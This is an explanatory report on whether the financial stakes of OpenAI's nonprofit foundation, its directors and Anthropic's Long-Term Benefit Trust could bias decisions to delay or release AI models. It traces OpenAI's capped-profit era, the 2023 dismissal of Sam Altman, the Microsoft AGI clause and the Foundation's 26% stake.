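# Nonprofit AI safety boards and their financial stake in the developer's valuation

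## How a stake in the company can bear on a decision to release a model

OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI models, have each given a separate body some power to keep the company to a safety mission. A nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that makes ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, the trustees of a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect a majority of its directors. Both the foundation and the trust are governance bodies, meaning boards, committees or trusts with formal power over a developer's decisions or who sits on its board.

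A nonprofit safety board may have to hold back a product that would earn a great deal of money. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company it controls, so holding back a product can make the Foundation poorer. Anthropic's design calls for trustees who have no stock in the company, share of its profits or pay tied to its performance. This difference may not matter, because the Foundation's directors are not allowed to keep any of its money.

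### Stock, valuation and control

Stock, or equity, divides the ownership of a company into shares. A stockholder has a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid its workers, suppliers and lenders. The share price is what buyers will currently pay for that claim, and multiplying it by the number of shares gives the company's valuation. Because the claim includes future profits, the valuation depends mostly on the profits investors expect later. A three-month delay to one model may reduce sales only slightly, but reduce the valuation by much more if investors conclude that a rival has pulled ahead.

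Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), so a market now sets its valuation. OpenAI is not publicly traded, and Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, cautions that its valuation is only an estimate. OpenAI's *Our structure* values the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion at the time of the company's October 2025 restructuring, which implies a valuation of about $500 billion for the company. The Foundation also has a warrant, a contractual right to more shares that is worth using only if the share price rises above a set level.

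A nonprofit can have power over an AI company without a financial stake in it, though the OpenAI Foundation has both. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors through a separate class of shares, Class N. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that it would keep control of the board even if it sold its entire 26% stake. Ebrahim instead equates the size of the stake with control, since shares usually carry votes, and concludes that the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control over OpenAI.

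### What the law asks of each body

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so it has no owners, and its directors must use its property for its stated purpose. US tax law forbids a charity to let its net earnings flow to private individuals, which the IRS, the federal tax agency, calls "inurement". Because a charity has no stockholders who can sue its directors, protecting its assets falls largely to a state's attorney general. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used that position to extract conditions from OpenAI when it restructured. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the Foundation, to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and to the public. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)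 sets out similar terms, including that within a year at least two Foundation directors would not sit on the company's board.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board and is not a separate legal entity. Its members are directors of the Foundation, a charity that holds $130 billion of stock in the company, and they owe the charity a director's duties.

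The LTBT is a purpose trust, which exists to carry out a declared purpose and needs no beneficiaries. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* revised the state's rules for such trusts in August 2025. Trustees may use the trust's property only for its intended purpose, and an "enforcer", appointed by the trust document or, failing that, by a court, can hold them to it. The document may give one person the sole right to sue. The revised section does not give the attorney general the supervisory role that the office has over charities. Some business owners put companies into purpose trusts to remove the profit motive from the people making business decisions, who, as the Oregon State Bar (2025) explains, will not benefit directly from higher profits.

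The companies under these bodies are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately serve the stockholders' financial interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance those interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. But only stockholders can enforce this duty, not the people the company harms, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A director's own stockholding does not by itself count as a conflict of interest in striking this balance, unless it would in an ordinary company.

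Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation (PBC) directors on July 29, 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, describe a dispute over a financing that could raise certain investors' share of a company from about 25% to nearly 85%. The court dismissed the claims against the directors who had negotiated it. It held that PBC directors who sell control need not consider only the price, and that the statute protects a decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. If that reasoning carries over, a PBC board that lost money by delaying a model on safety grounds should be fairly safe in court, as should a disinterested board that released the model after looking at the same evidence.

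OpenAI Group's charter is stricter on safety and security matters, where directors may consider only the mission and not, in the memorandum's wording, "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule covers members of the SSC. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, the rule, read plainly, also bars them from considering the Foundation's own gains. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, took the rule as a sign that the attorneys general saw an inherent conflict between stockholders and the public on such decisions.

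### Delaying or stopping a release

Before releasing a model to outside users, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or at helping someone build a weapon, and decides what safeguards the model needs. Stokel-Walker reports that at OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and makes recommendations, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative then makes the decision. Under the California memorandum, the SSC may require further safety measures, up to halting the release, even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds.

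A committee that can delay a release, even indefinitely, will probably use that power mostly to hold a launch for some weeks, either for another round of tests or to let developers finish a safeguard. The LTBT's influence on releases is indirect, because its power is over who the directors are. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that expressly sends release decisions to the board.

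Because a release can be delayed for a shorter or longer time, a financial stake could affect the decision through even small shifts in judgment. A member of a governance body might find an ambiguous test result slightly more reassuring than they otherwise would, or ask one fewer question, without ever deciding that profit outranks safety.

### Three channels for money

The simplest kind of stake is a *personal stake*, meaning a member's own stock, pay or business interest that depends on the developer's success. A director with $10 million of shares gains $100,000 when the company's value rises by 1%. The inurement ban does not cover this gain, because it comes from the director's own shares and not from the charity's earnings. Owning no stock does not entirely remove the interest. Altman has no equity in OpenAI, a choice he discussed in an interview covered in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will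 put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026). But managers also have what *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2014) calls human capital tied up with their firm, meaning skills and a career that lose value if the firm fails.

*Indirect interests* reach a member through another organization. A director may run a business that buys the developer's models, invest elsewhere in the AI sector, or work for a university that receives the developer's donations. Not For Private Gain (2026) argued in September that a majority of the directors on OpenAI's two boards are entangled with its business, including through running companies that are significant customers and holding interests in the sector. These ties may not all favor release. A customer or an investor in a chip supplier probably wants the better model released sooner, but an investor in a rival developer might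 gain from a delay.

An *institutional stake* is stock or stock rights that the governance body itself owns. It is harder to see why this kind of stake would sway directors, since they can never take the money for themselves, even if the stake is worth a billion dollars.

One reason directors may care about OpenAI's share price is that the stock pays for the charity's work. The Foundation funds work on curing diseases, on jobs and on society's resilience to AI. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, the 26% stake accounts for most of the Foundation's valuation, so each 1% rise in OpenAI's share price adds more than a billion dollars to what it could eventually give away. Directors are also expected to care about funding. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors of Charitable Organizations*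 states that directors must help their organization obtain adequate resources. Minnesota law does not govern the Foundation, but this expectation is not unique to Minnesota. For now, though, the incentive is easy to overstate, because another billion dollars would not have changed what the Foundation could afford in 2025. It made about $41 million in grants that year and ended it with about $167 billion in OpenAI stock and share rights, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

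The standing that comes with running a large nonprofit may count for more. The California memorandum describes a nonprofit that could become one of the largest in the world, and the people who run such an institution have access to governments and scientists that directors of an ordinary charity do not. They can gain this standing and access without taking any money themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, raised the worry with Stokel-Walker when discussing the many Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

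The duty to preserve charitable assets seems to merit the most attention, because it gives even a conscientious director a proper reason to watch the share price. The attorney general's role includes protecting those assets, and the California memorandum relies on OpenAI's representation that the restructuring was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Charities in nearly every state are also subject to a prudent-investment law, which, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charities*, requires them to decide within a reasonable time whether to keep or sell the assets they receive. A Foundation director who follows the mission-only rule and blocks a release on safety grounds breaches no duty by doing so, even if the stake then falls by several billion dollars. But unlike a trustee with no stock to look after, that director is responsible for the stake and cannot disregard the loss.

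### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a charity owns $100 billion of a company worth $400 billion. Releasing a model now instead of after more safety work would add 1% to the company's value, but it also carries a 0.1% chance of an accident that ends the company and does $10 trillion of harm to other people. The charity's stake would gain $1 billion from the release, less about $100 million in expected losses from an accident, while the expected harm to other people would be $10 billion.

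| Expected effect of releasing now | Charity's own books | Everyone's gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the company's value | +$1.0 billion | +$4.0 billion |
| Loss of the company (0.1% chance) | −$0.1 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| Harm to others (0.1% chance) | none | −$10.0 billion |
| Total | about +$0.9 billion | about −$6.4 billion |

The columns differ because a stockholder can lose no more than the value of the stake. After an accident, the shares are worth nothing whether the harm to others was $1 trillion or $10 trillion. The charity's small share of the company does not explain the difference, since an owner of all the stock would still come out $3.6 billion ahead.

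Lawsuits do not close the gap. A company worth $400 billion could pay at most 4% of a $10 trillion damages bill, and it would be ruined even without the lawsuit. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay its full damages judgment-proof. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that every AI firm is judgment-proof for a sufficiently large catastrophe, and cited an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. By that measure, $10 trillion is extreme but not fanciful. A fuller version of the argument in Lawfare identifies two results. The firm has too little reason to take care (underdeterrence), and the victims go unpaid (undercompensation). The legal scholar Gabriel Weil treats such uncompensated risk, which economists call a negative externality, as the core policy problem of frontier AI.

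Release is financially worthwhile for the charity until the chance of disaster reaches about 1 in 100, but when the effects on everyone are counted, it stops being worthwhile at about 1 in 2,600. Release is therefore in the charity's financial interest but against the public interest across a wide range of risks, and it is doubtful that anyone can estimate the danger of a new model precisely enough to say where in that range it falls.

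This problem goes away for smaller accidents. If a flaw has a 10% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and the courts make the company pay in full, the expected cost is $5 billion against a gain of $4 billion. The charity's quarter share is a cost of $1.25 billion against a gain of $1 billion. The expected result is a loss in both cases, so a charity that looked only at its portfolio would make the right decision. The limited-loss argument applies to catastrophes and has little bearing on ordinary product defects and lawsuits.

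The example also leaves out what users would gain from having the model sooner. If that came to more than $6.4 billion, the right-hand column would favor release too. Nor does the example show what directors actually do, since a board that follows a mission of benefiting humanity should be working from the right-hand column. But even directors with no financial motive could find reason to favor release. They may believe, perhaps correctly, that a dollar of their charity's grants does far more good than a dollar held by an ordinary investor. If they value the charity's dollars at a little over eight times other people's, the right-hand total becomes positive and releasing the model looks like the humane choice.

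The closest evidence comes from banking, where one firm's failure can also spread losses far beyond its owners. According to the Global Solutions Initiative's *Addressing excessive risk taking in the financial sector*, company law has managers weigh expected value only for the firm and its investors. That is tolerable when the side effects are small, but Armour and Gordon argue that it failed badly in the financial crisis. They reason that liability deters very little if it takes effect only once a firm is already bankrupt, and that the prospect of a government rescue weakens the deterrent further. They cite four studies to support the claim that the bank executives with the strongest incentives to raise the share price worked at the firms that took the greatest risks and suffered the greatest losses. This is a correlation, and it concerns executives who could keep their gains, so it supports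 the worry about personal stakes much more directly than the worry about a charity's endowment.

### The case for letting overseers hold a stake

Most thinking about corporate governance holds instead that people with power over a company should have a financial stake in it. Armour and Gordon criticize this orthodox view but describe it fairly. When thousands of investors each own a small share of a company, none has much reason to watch its managers as closely as a sole owner would. Where the law makes the company pay for the harm it causes, the stockholders bear that cost, so an overseer who thinks like a stockholder will take the harm into account.

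A charity with most of its wealth in one developer also resembles a sole owner in its exposure to the company's failure. Armour and Gordon note that investors who spread their money over many companies want each company to take more risk than a sole owner would, because they can absorb the failure of one. An accident that destroyed the developer would destroy most of the charity's wealth too, which ought to make the charity a more cautious overseer than an ordinary fund manager.

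But having its wealth in one stock can also give the charity a reason to favor a risky release. Armour and Gordon argue that diversified stockholders should want less risk where a failure would damage the whole economy, since they own the rest of the economy as well. In the example, an investor with 1% of the company and 1% of everything the accident would damage expects to lose $64 million from the release, while the charity expects to gain $900 million.

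A stake also gives a nonprofit money that doesn't depend on yearly payments from the developer. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) warns that a company that funds its overseers directly can use the funding as leverage over their decisions. A nonprofit with its own assets can hire lawyers and technical experts even if the company would rather it didn't. But it may not do so. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence, as of September 2026, that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

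This last benefit does not depend on what the money is invested in, since an endowment of government bonds would pay for the same lawyers and experts. The developer's own stock adds a closer financial interest in how the company does. In the example, that interest consists of an expected gain of $1 billion from releasing the model and an expected loss of $0.1 billion.

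## OpenAI from 2019 to 2023: capped profits and directors without a stake

Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI tried to limit both what investors could earn and how many directors could profit personally. It had started as a nonprofit in 2015, but its leaders came to believe they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. In March 2019, it announced OpenAI LP, a partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees became limited partners with a claim on its profits, and they signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

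### The profit cap

Each limited partner could receive at most an agreed multiple of its investment, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors. Fortune (2019) reported that this round included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. According to *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the firm invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, so it could receive at most $5 billion.

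| Total return on the $50 million | Khosla Ventures keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million (10 times) | $500 million | nothing |
| $5 billion (100 times) | $5 billion | nothing |
| $10 billion (200 times) | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $50 billion (1,000 times) | $5 billion | $45 billion |

The firm had bought about 5% of OpenAI, so the nonprofit would receive nothing from this investment until the whole company was worth about $100 billion, or more once later investors had diluted the 5%. In November 2023, a planned share sale valued OpenAI at $86 billion, still below that threshold.

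In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found among court filings, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the profit cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

Later investors negotiated lower multiples. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits", according to the post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Microsoft's terms fit that description. GeekWire describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected a return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, or about seven times. But $92 billion is far more than the $5 billion that a 100-times cap allows on a $50 million investment, so investors would receive much more before the nonprofit could claim the surplus.

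The fullest account of the 2023 terms comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused it of betraying its charitable mission. Fortune (2026) reported that the case ended in May 2026 without a ruling on the merits because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay everyone with a capped claim. According to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), the nonprofit had its own capped claim worth $6.08 billion, which was 100 times the $60.8 million value of the intellectual property it had contributed and about 2.2% of the $275 billion. The investors' caps were due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. If all the capped claims grew at that rate, the $275 billion would become about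 $570 billion in four years.

Schizer argued that the nonprofit gave up significant value in the 2023 deal without properly evaluating what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion, and asked what part of its mission the nonprofit could not afford. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. If Schizer is right, keeping most directors free of a personal stake did not make the board a good negotiator for the charity.

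Because of the cap, the nonprofit had little to lose from an ordinary delay. If a postponed launch had cut an $86 billion valuation by 1%, or $860 million, a 2.2% share of that loss would have been about $19 million. A 1% fall today would cost the nonprofit more than a billion dollars.

However, a claim that pays only above a threshold can also reward gambling. Suppose OpenAI could either earn $200 billion for certain or toss a coin for $400 billion or nothing. Both options average $200 billion, but if the first $275 billion went to others, the nonprofit would receive nothing from the first option and an average of $62.5 billion from the second. There is no sign that directors reasoned this way. Still, OpenAI hoped to earn sums that large by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable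 work". The surplus was therefore most likely to come from the technology that the nonprofit was supposed to be most careful about. OpenAI replaced the capped claims with ordinary stock in October 2025.

### The two conflict rules

In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI also said that only a minority of directors could hold "financial stakes in the partnership at one time". Only directors without such stakes could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests and the nonprofit's mission "may conflict".

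Because of the word "may", the voting rule covers possible conflicts as well as actual ones. OpenAI's example was payouts to investors and employees. The company did not mention model releases, though the wording seems to cover a launch that investors wanted and safety staff opposed. It also did not explain who would decide whether a vote fell under the rule, and a director with shares might not see a conflict that a director without shares would see.

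The phrase "financial stakes in the partnership" is narrower. It covers a director's shares, but apparently not a salary or a business that buys OpenAI's products. The wording leaves unclear whether it covers interests held through another organization, such as Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, which was an investor in March 2019 while Hoffman was a director. Indirect interests also came up at the trial, where Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged Altman's 2023 testimony to the Senate. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman had told senators that he had no equity in OpenAI but had not disclosed an indirect interest.

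Investors could also block some decisions themselves. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money had to approve a change to OpenAI's structure, a merger or a distribution of profits. GeekWire found that Microsoft had contributed 85%, so Microsoft could block any of these without a seat on the board.

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's next investment. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, testified that Altman had described a $100 million revenue target for 2022 as important for continued funding from Microsoft. A rule about directors' shares does little to relieve this pressure, because even a director with no stake could reasonably worry that the company could not continue its research if its main investor stopped funding it.

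### The power to declare AGI

The board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's licenses covered only earlier technology, so they would not cover a system that the six directors had declared to be AGI, as VentureBeat explained in 2023. Under the 2019 rules, directors with shares would presumably have had to sit out that vote.

A finding of AGI would have cost Microsoft much more than its capped return, though the amount is hard to estimate. In 2019, Hood expected that if OpenAI succeeded, most of the money would come through Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business. By the time of the trial, Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship, according to testimony reported by Quartz (2026). Such a finding would have cut Microsoft off from the models it needed to keep that business growing.

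The companies' 2023 agreement seems to have left the board much less room for judgment. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that the agreement treated AGI as reached only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Under that definition, the directors could not have cut Microsoft off until OpenAI had the means to pay it. At the trial, Molo said the 2023 agreement also gave Microsoft access to AGI, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public account of the exclusion.

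In October 2025, the board lost the final say over whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the terms in OpenAI (2025), an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 either way. A verified declaration would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early, so Microsoft had a good reason to want outsiders to check.

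That incentive has since gone. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that the payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. OpenAI pays 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and The Information put the cap at $38 billion. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is defunct, and declaring AGI no longer appears to affect payments between the two companies. This makes an honest declaration easier, but the board has also lost a power that could once have ended its largest investor's access to new models.

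### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. Three of the four, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outside directors with no equity in the company. The fourth was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who owned about $4 billion in vested shares, according to Heath (2026). The majority therefore included one member with a financial stake, although that stake gave him a strong reason to vote against the dismissal.

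In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), the directors said they dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They did not cite a decision about releasing a model. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the statement was accurate and that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The new board relied on this finding in May 2024 when it rejected former directors' claims that safety concerns had made the dismissal necessary, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

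The complaint about candor did have some bearing on releases, however, because a board that learns of a launch afterward cannot delay it, whatever financial stake its members have. McCauley and Toner testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Altman called the launch a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. CBS News reported that, at the 2026 trial, Toner described a pattern of behavior that included resisting the board's oversight.

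The dismissal immediately put other people's money at risk. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy stock from employees at the $86 billion valuation. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the deal was in doubt. The investors had planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. If employees had sold all of that $1 billion, the roughly 700 people who worked there would have received an average of about $1.4 million each.

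Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning before the board told Altman he was fired. By Saturday evening, its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman and OpenAI's staff. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the team and matching their pay and unvested equity would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI.

On Monday, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. The letter cited Microsoft's assurance that it had jobs for all of them, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board made up of former Twitter chair Bret Taylor, former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo. The share sale was soon going ahead again,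 according to *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark).

### Why the board lost

One explanation is that a mostly disinterested board lost because of money held by other people. Toner's testimony supports this. According to Luciano-Adams, Toner told the court that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the directors because it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage.

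Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. Altman discussed candidates with its chief executive, Satya Nadella, who rejected some and suggested others. Nadella testified that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that OpenAI's board could have ignored him. The outgoing directors formally appointed the new ones, as Taylor pointed out, but they did so while nearly all of OpenAI's staff were threatening to quit.

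The employees' motives are harder to determine. In their letter, they accused the directors of incompetence and of undermining the mission, but they could have sincerely believed this while also hoping to sell shares. Sutskever, who had far more at stake than most of them, changed sides within days and signed the letter. He said in court that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, which is consistent with protecting $4 billion or with caring only about the research.

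The other explanation is that the directors failed to explain their decision. According to Good Morning America, WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever had written them a memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, but their public statement gave no examples. Nadella testified that he could not get a straight answer from the board. He suspected jealousy or a misunderstanding and called the affair "amateur city". WilmerHale was working for the board that had replaced these directors, but it still concluded that the old board had broad discretion to dismiss Altman, even though his conduct "did not mandate removal", as Fortune (2024) reported.

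Poor communication probably made the board's defeat quicker and more complete. A fuller explanation would probably have won over some of the staff, and it might have made Microsoft slower to offer Altman a job. But employees would still have had an interest in the share sale, and Microsoft would still have had an interest in keeping the team away from its competitors. Employees and investors can reject a board's decision even when rules about directors' shares protect the vote from the directors' own interests.

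Holding back a model might not provoke the same response. A few weeks' delay would harm employees much less than losing their chief executive, and the directors could point to test results to explain it. An indefinite halt to a major product just before a share sale would be much closer to what happened in November 2023.

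## The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake and its warrant

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that replaced the nonprofit's claim on the company's profits with ordinary stock. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. According to OpenAI, they all own the same type of stock, so each gains in proportion when the company's value rises. The Foundation also received a warrant that will give it more shares in 2040 if the share price has risen more than tenfold by then.

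Under the old terms, the nonprofit was due about 2% of the first $275 billion that OpenAI paid out, and everything beyond that amount. It now has a claim on about a quarter of all payouts.

### The argument over the size of the share

Earlier proposals would have given the nonprofit between 10% and 20% of the company. In September 2025, OpenAI said the stake would exceed $100 billion, which was a fifth of a $500 billion valuation.

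By then, a hostile bid had made the lower figures harder to defend. In February 2025, investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of OpenAI. Musk was already suing OpenAI, and his lawyers told the court that the group would withdraw the offer if OpenAI gave up its conversion. Otherwise, they argued, the nonprofit should receive what an outside buyer would pay. The letter of intent, which Fortune (2025) published, asked OpenAI to keep running the business as usual while the offer stood. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer.

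At the end of March 2025, a funding round valued OpenAI at $300 billion. Musk's bid equaled about 32% of that valuation, well above the $30 billion to $60 billion that a 10% to 20% share would have been worth. This comparison makes the bid look a little better than it was, because Musk's group would also have taken control of OpenAI, and Musk owned a competitor, xAI, that stood to gain from the purchase. The Foundation kept its control, and by October it held stock worth a third more than Musk had offered, so on those numbers rejecting the bid was a good financial decision.

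Others thought even 26% was far too little. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger thezvi argued that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Whether that is right depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. The table applies the 2023 terms, as David Schizer described them at the Musk trial, to different totals.

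| Total OpenAI pays out to its owners | Nonprofit's part under the 2023 terms | A 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion (2%) | $26 billion |
| $275 billion | $6 billion (2%) | $72 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion (46%) | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion (73%) | $260 billion |

The stock is the better deal up to a total of about $360 billion, and the old claim exceeds half of the total above about $540 billion. Because the investors' caps were due to rise by 20% a year, the $540 billion threshold would have reached about $1.1 trillion after four years. The table also leaves out any claims that OpenAI sold after 2023. The argument that the nonprofit held the bulk of the profits therefore depends on OpenAI becoming enormously profitable, as OpenAI itself hoped. The price the Foundation got should look good to someone who doubts that AGI will arrive soon, but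 too low to someone who shares the company's expectations.

The nonprofit also could not spend its old claim. According to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the nonprofit had only about $14 million at the start of 2025. Investors disliked the structure too. Sherwood News' *OpenAI completes its restructuring* reported that OpenAI risked losing $20 billion from the Japanese investment company SoftBank if it missed a year-end deadline for the restructuring. If the nonprofit had refused to give up any of its claim, it might have ended up with a larger share of a weaker company.

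That deadline should also have given the nonprofit bargaining power, since the restructuring needed its agreement. It is unclear how hard the directors bargained, because a single board governed both the nonprofit and the company. OpenAI responds that the directors took advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously.

Paying the nonprofit in cash would also have had an advantage, because a charity with $130 billion in government bonds would have no financial reason to care whether OpenAI's next launch was on time. But OpenAI could not have found the money. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* put the company's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion. Money from new investors would have had to go to the nonprofit instead of to computing power. The nonprofit would also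 have missed the later rise in the share price, which was worth more than $50 billion to the Foundation within a few months.

A smaller cash payment alongside the stock looks more feasible. Even $10 billion would have covered ten years of grants at the rate the Foundation announced in 2026, giving its directors one less reason to watch the share price.

### What the stake is worth now

Each published value of the stake has been higher than the last. In its tax filing, the Foundation valued its stock at $140.2 billion as of December 31, 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* that a new funding round had raised the stake's value to over $180 billion. By September, the critics at Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion.

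The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen over the same period, because issuing new shares to raise money reduces each existing owner's fraction of the company. Parameter reported on an unofficial ownership table, circulated online in April 2026, that valued OpenAI at $852 billion after a $122 billion funding round and listed the Foundation's stake as 25.8%. Those figures are hard to reconcile with what OpenAI and Not For Private Gain reported, because a 25.8% stake would be worth about $220 billion, more than either of them gave. If the company was worth $730 billion before the new money came in, a 26% stake was worth about $190 billion, which fits their reports. The new investors would then own about 14% of the enlarged company, and the Foundation's share would drop to about 22%.

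Dilution of this kind does not reduce the value of the Foundation's stake if the new investors pay a fair price, because the $122 billion they add to the company offsets the Foundation's smaller share of it.

OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not clarified whether its own 5% would come from new shares or from existing ones, which could include the Foundation's. At an $852 billion valuation, 5% is worth about $43 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares, all the owners would share the cost, and the Foundation would lose about $10 billion. If the shares came from the Foundation alone, it would lose $43 billion, more than a fifth of its holding, while Microsoft and the other investors would lose nothing.

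The valuation may also stop rising. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. A board deciding whether to delay a launch in such a quarter would know that investors were already disappointed.

### The stake beside the grant budget

In March 2026, the Foundation pledged to give away $1 billion over the following year (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, 2026). By early December, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026). It gave only $41 million in 2025.

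If delaying a model lowered OpenAI's share price by 2%, the Foundation would lose $4 billion on a $200 billion stake, or about four years of grants at the pledged rate. A director who spends most meetings on grants for disease research could easily see the delay as a loss of four years of that research.

The delay would cost the grants program very little. The Foundation plans to spend about $1 billion in a year, or about 0.5% of its stake. If it raised that money by selling shares at a price 2% lower, it would have to sell about 2% more of them, worth about $20 million. The price might also recover once the model came out.

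In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience but gave no timetable. The Foundation could lose about $175 billion of its $200 billion and still have enough to honor this longer-term commitment.

The margin would be smaller if the Foundation spent faster. Not For Private Gain compares the Foundation's budget with the 5% of assets that US law requires a private foundation to spend each year, about $10 billion in this case. At that rate, a $4 billion loss would cut annual grants by about $200 million. Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the requirement does not apply because the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity. Not For Private Gain nonetheless finds the slow pace surprising, given that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system worth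 calling AGI by the end of 2026.

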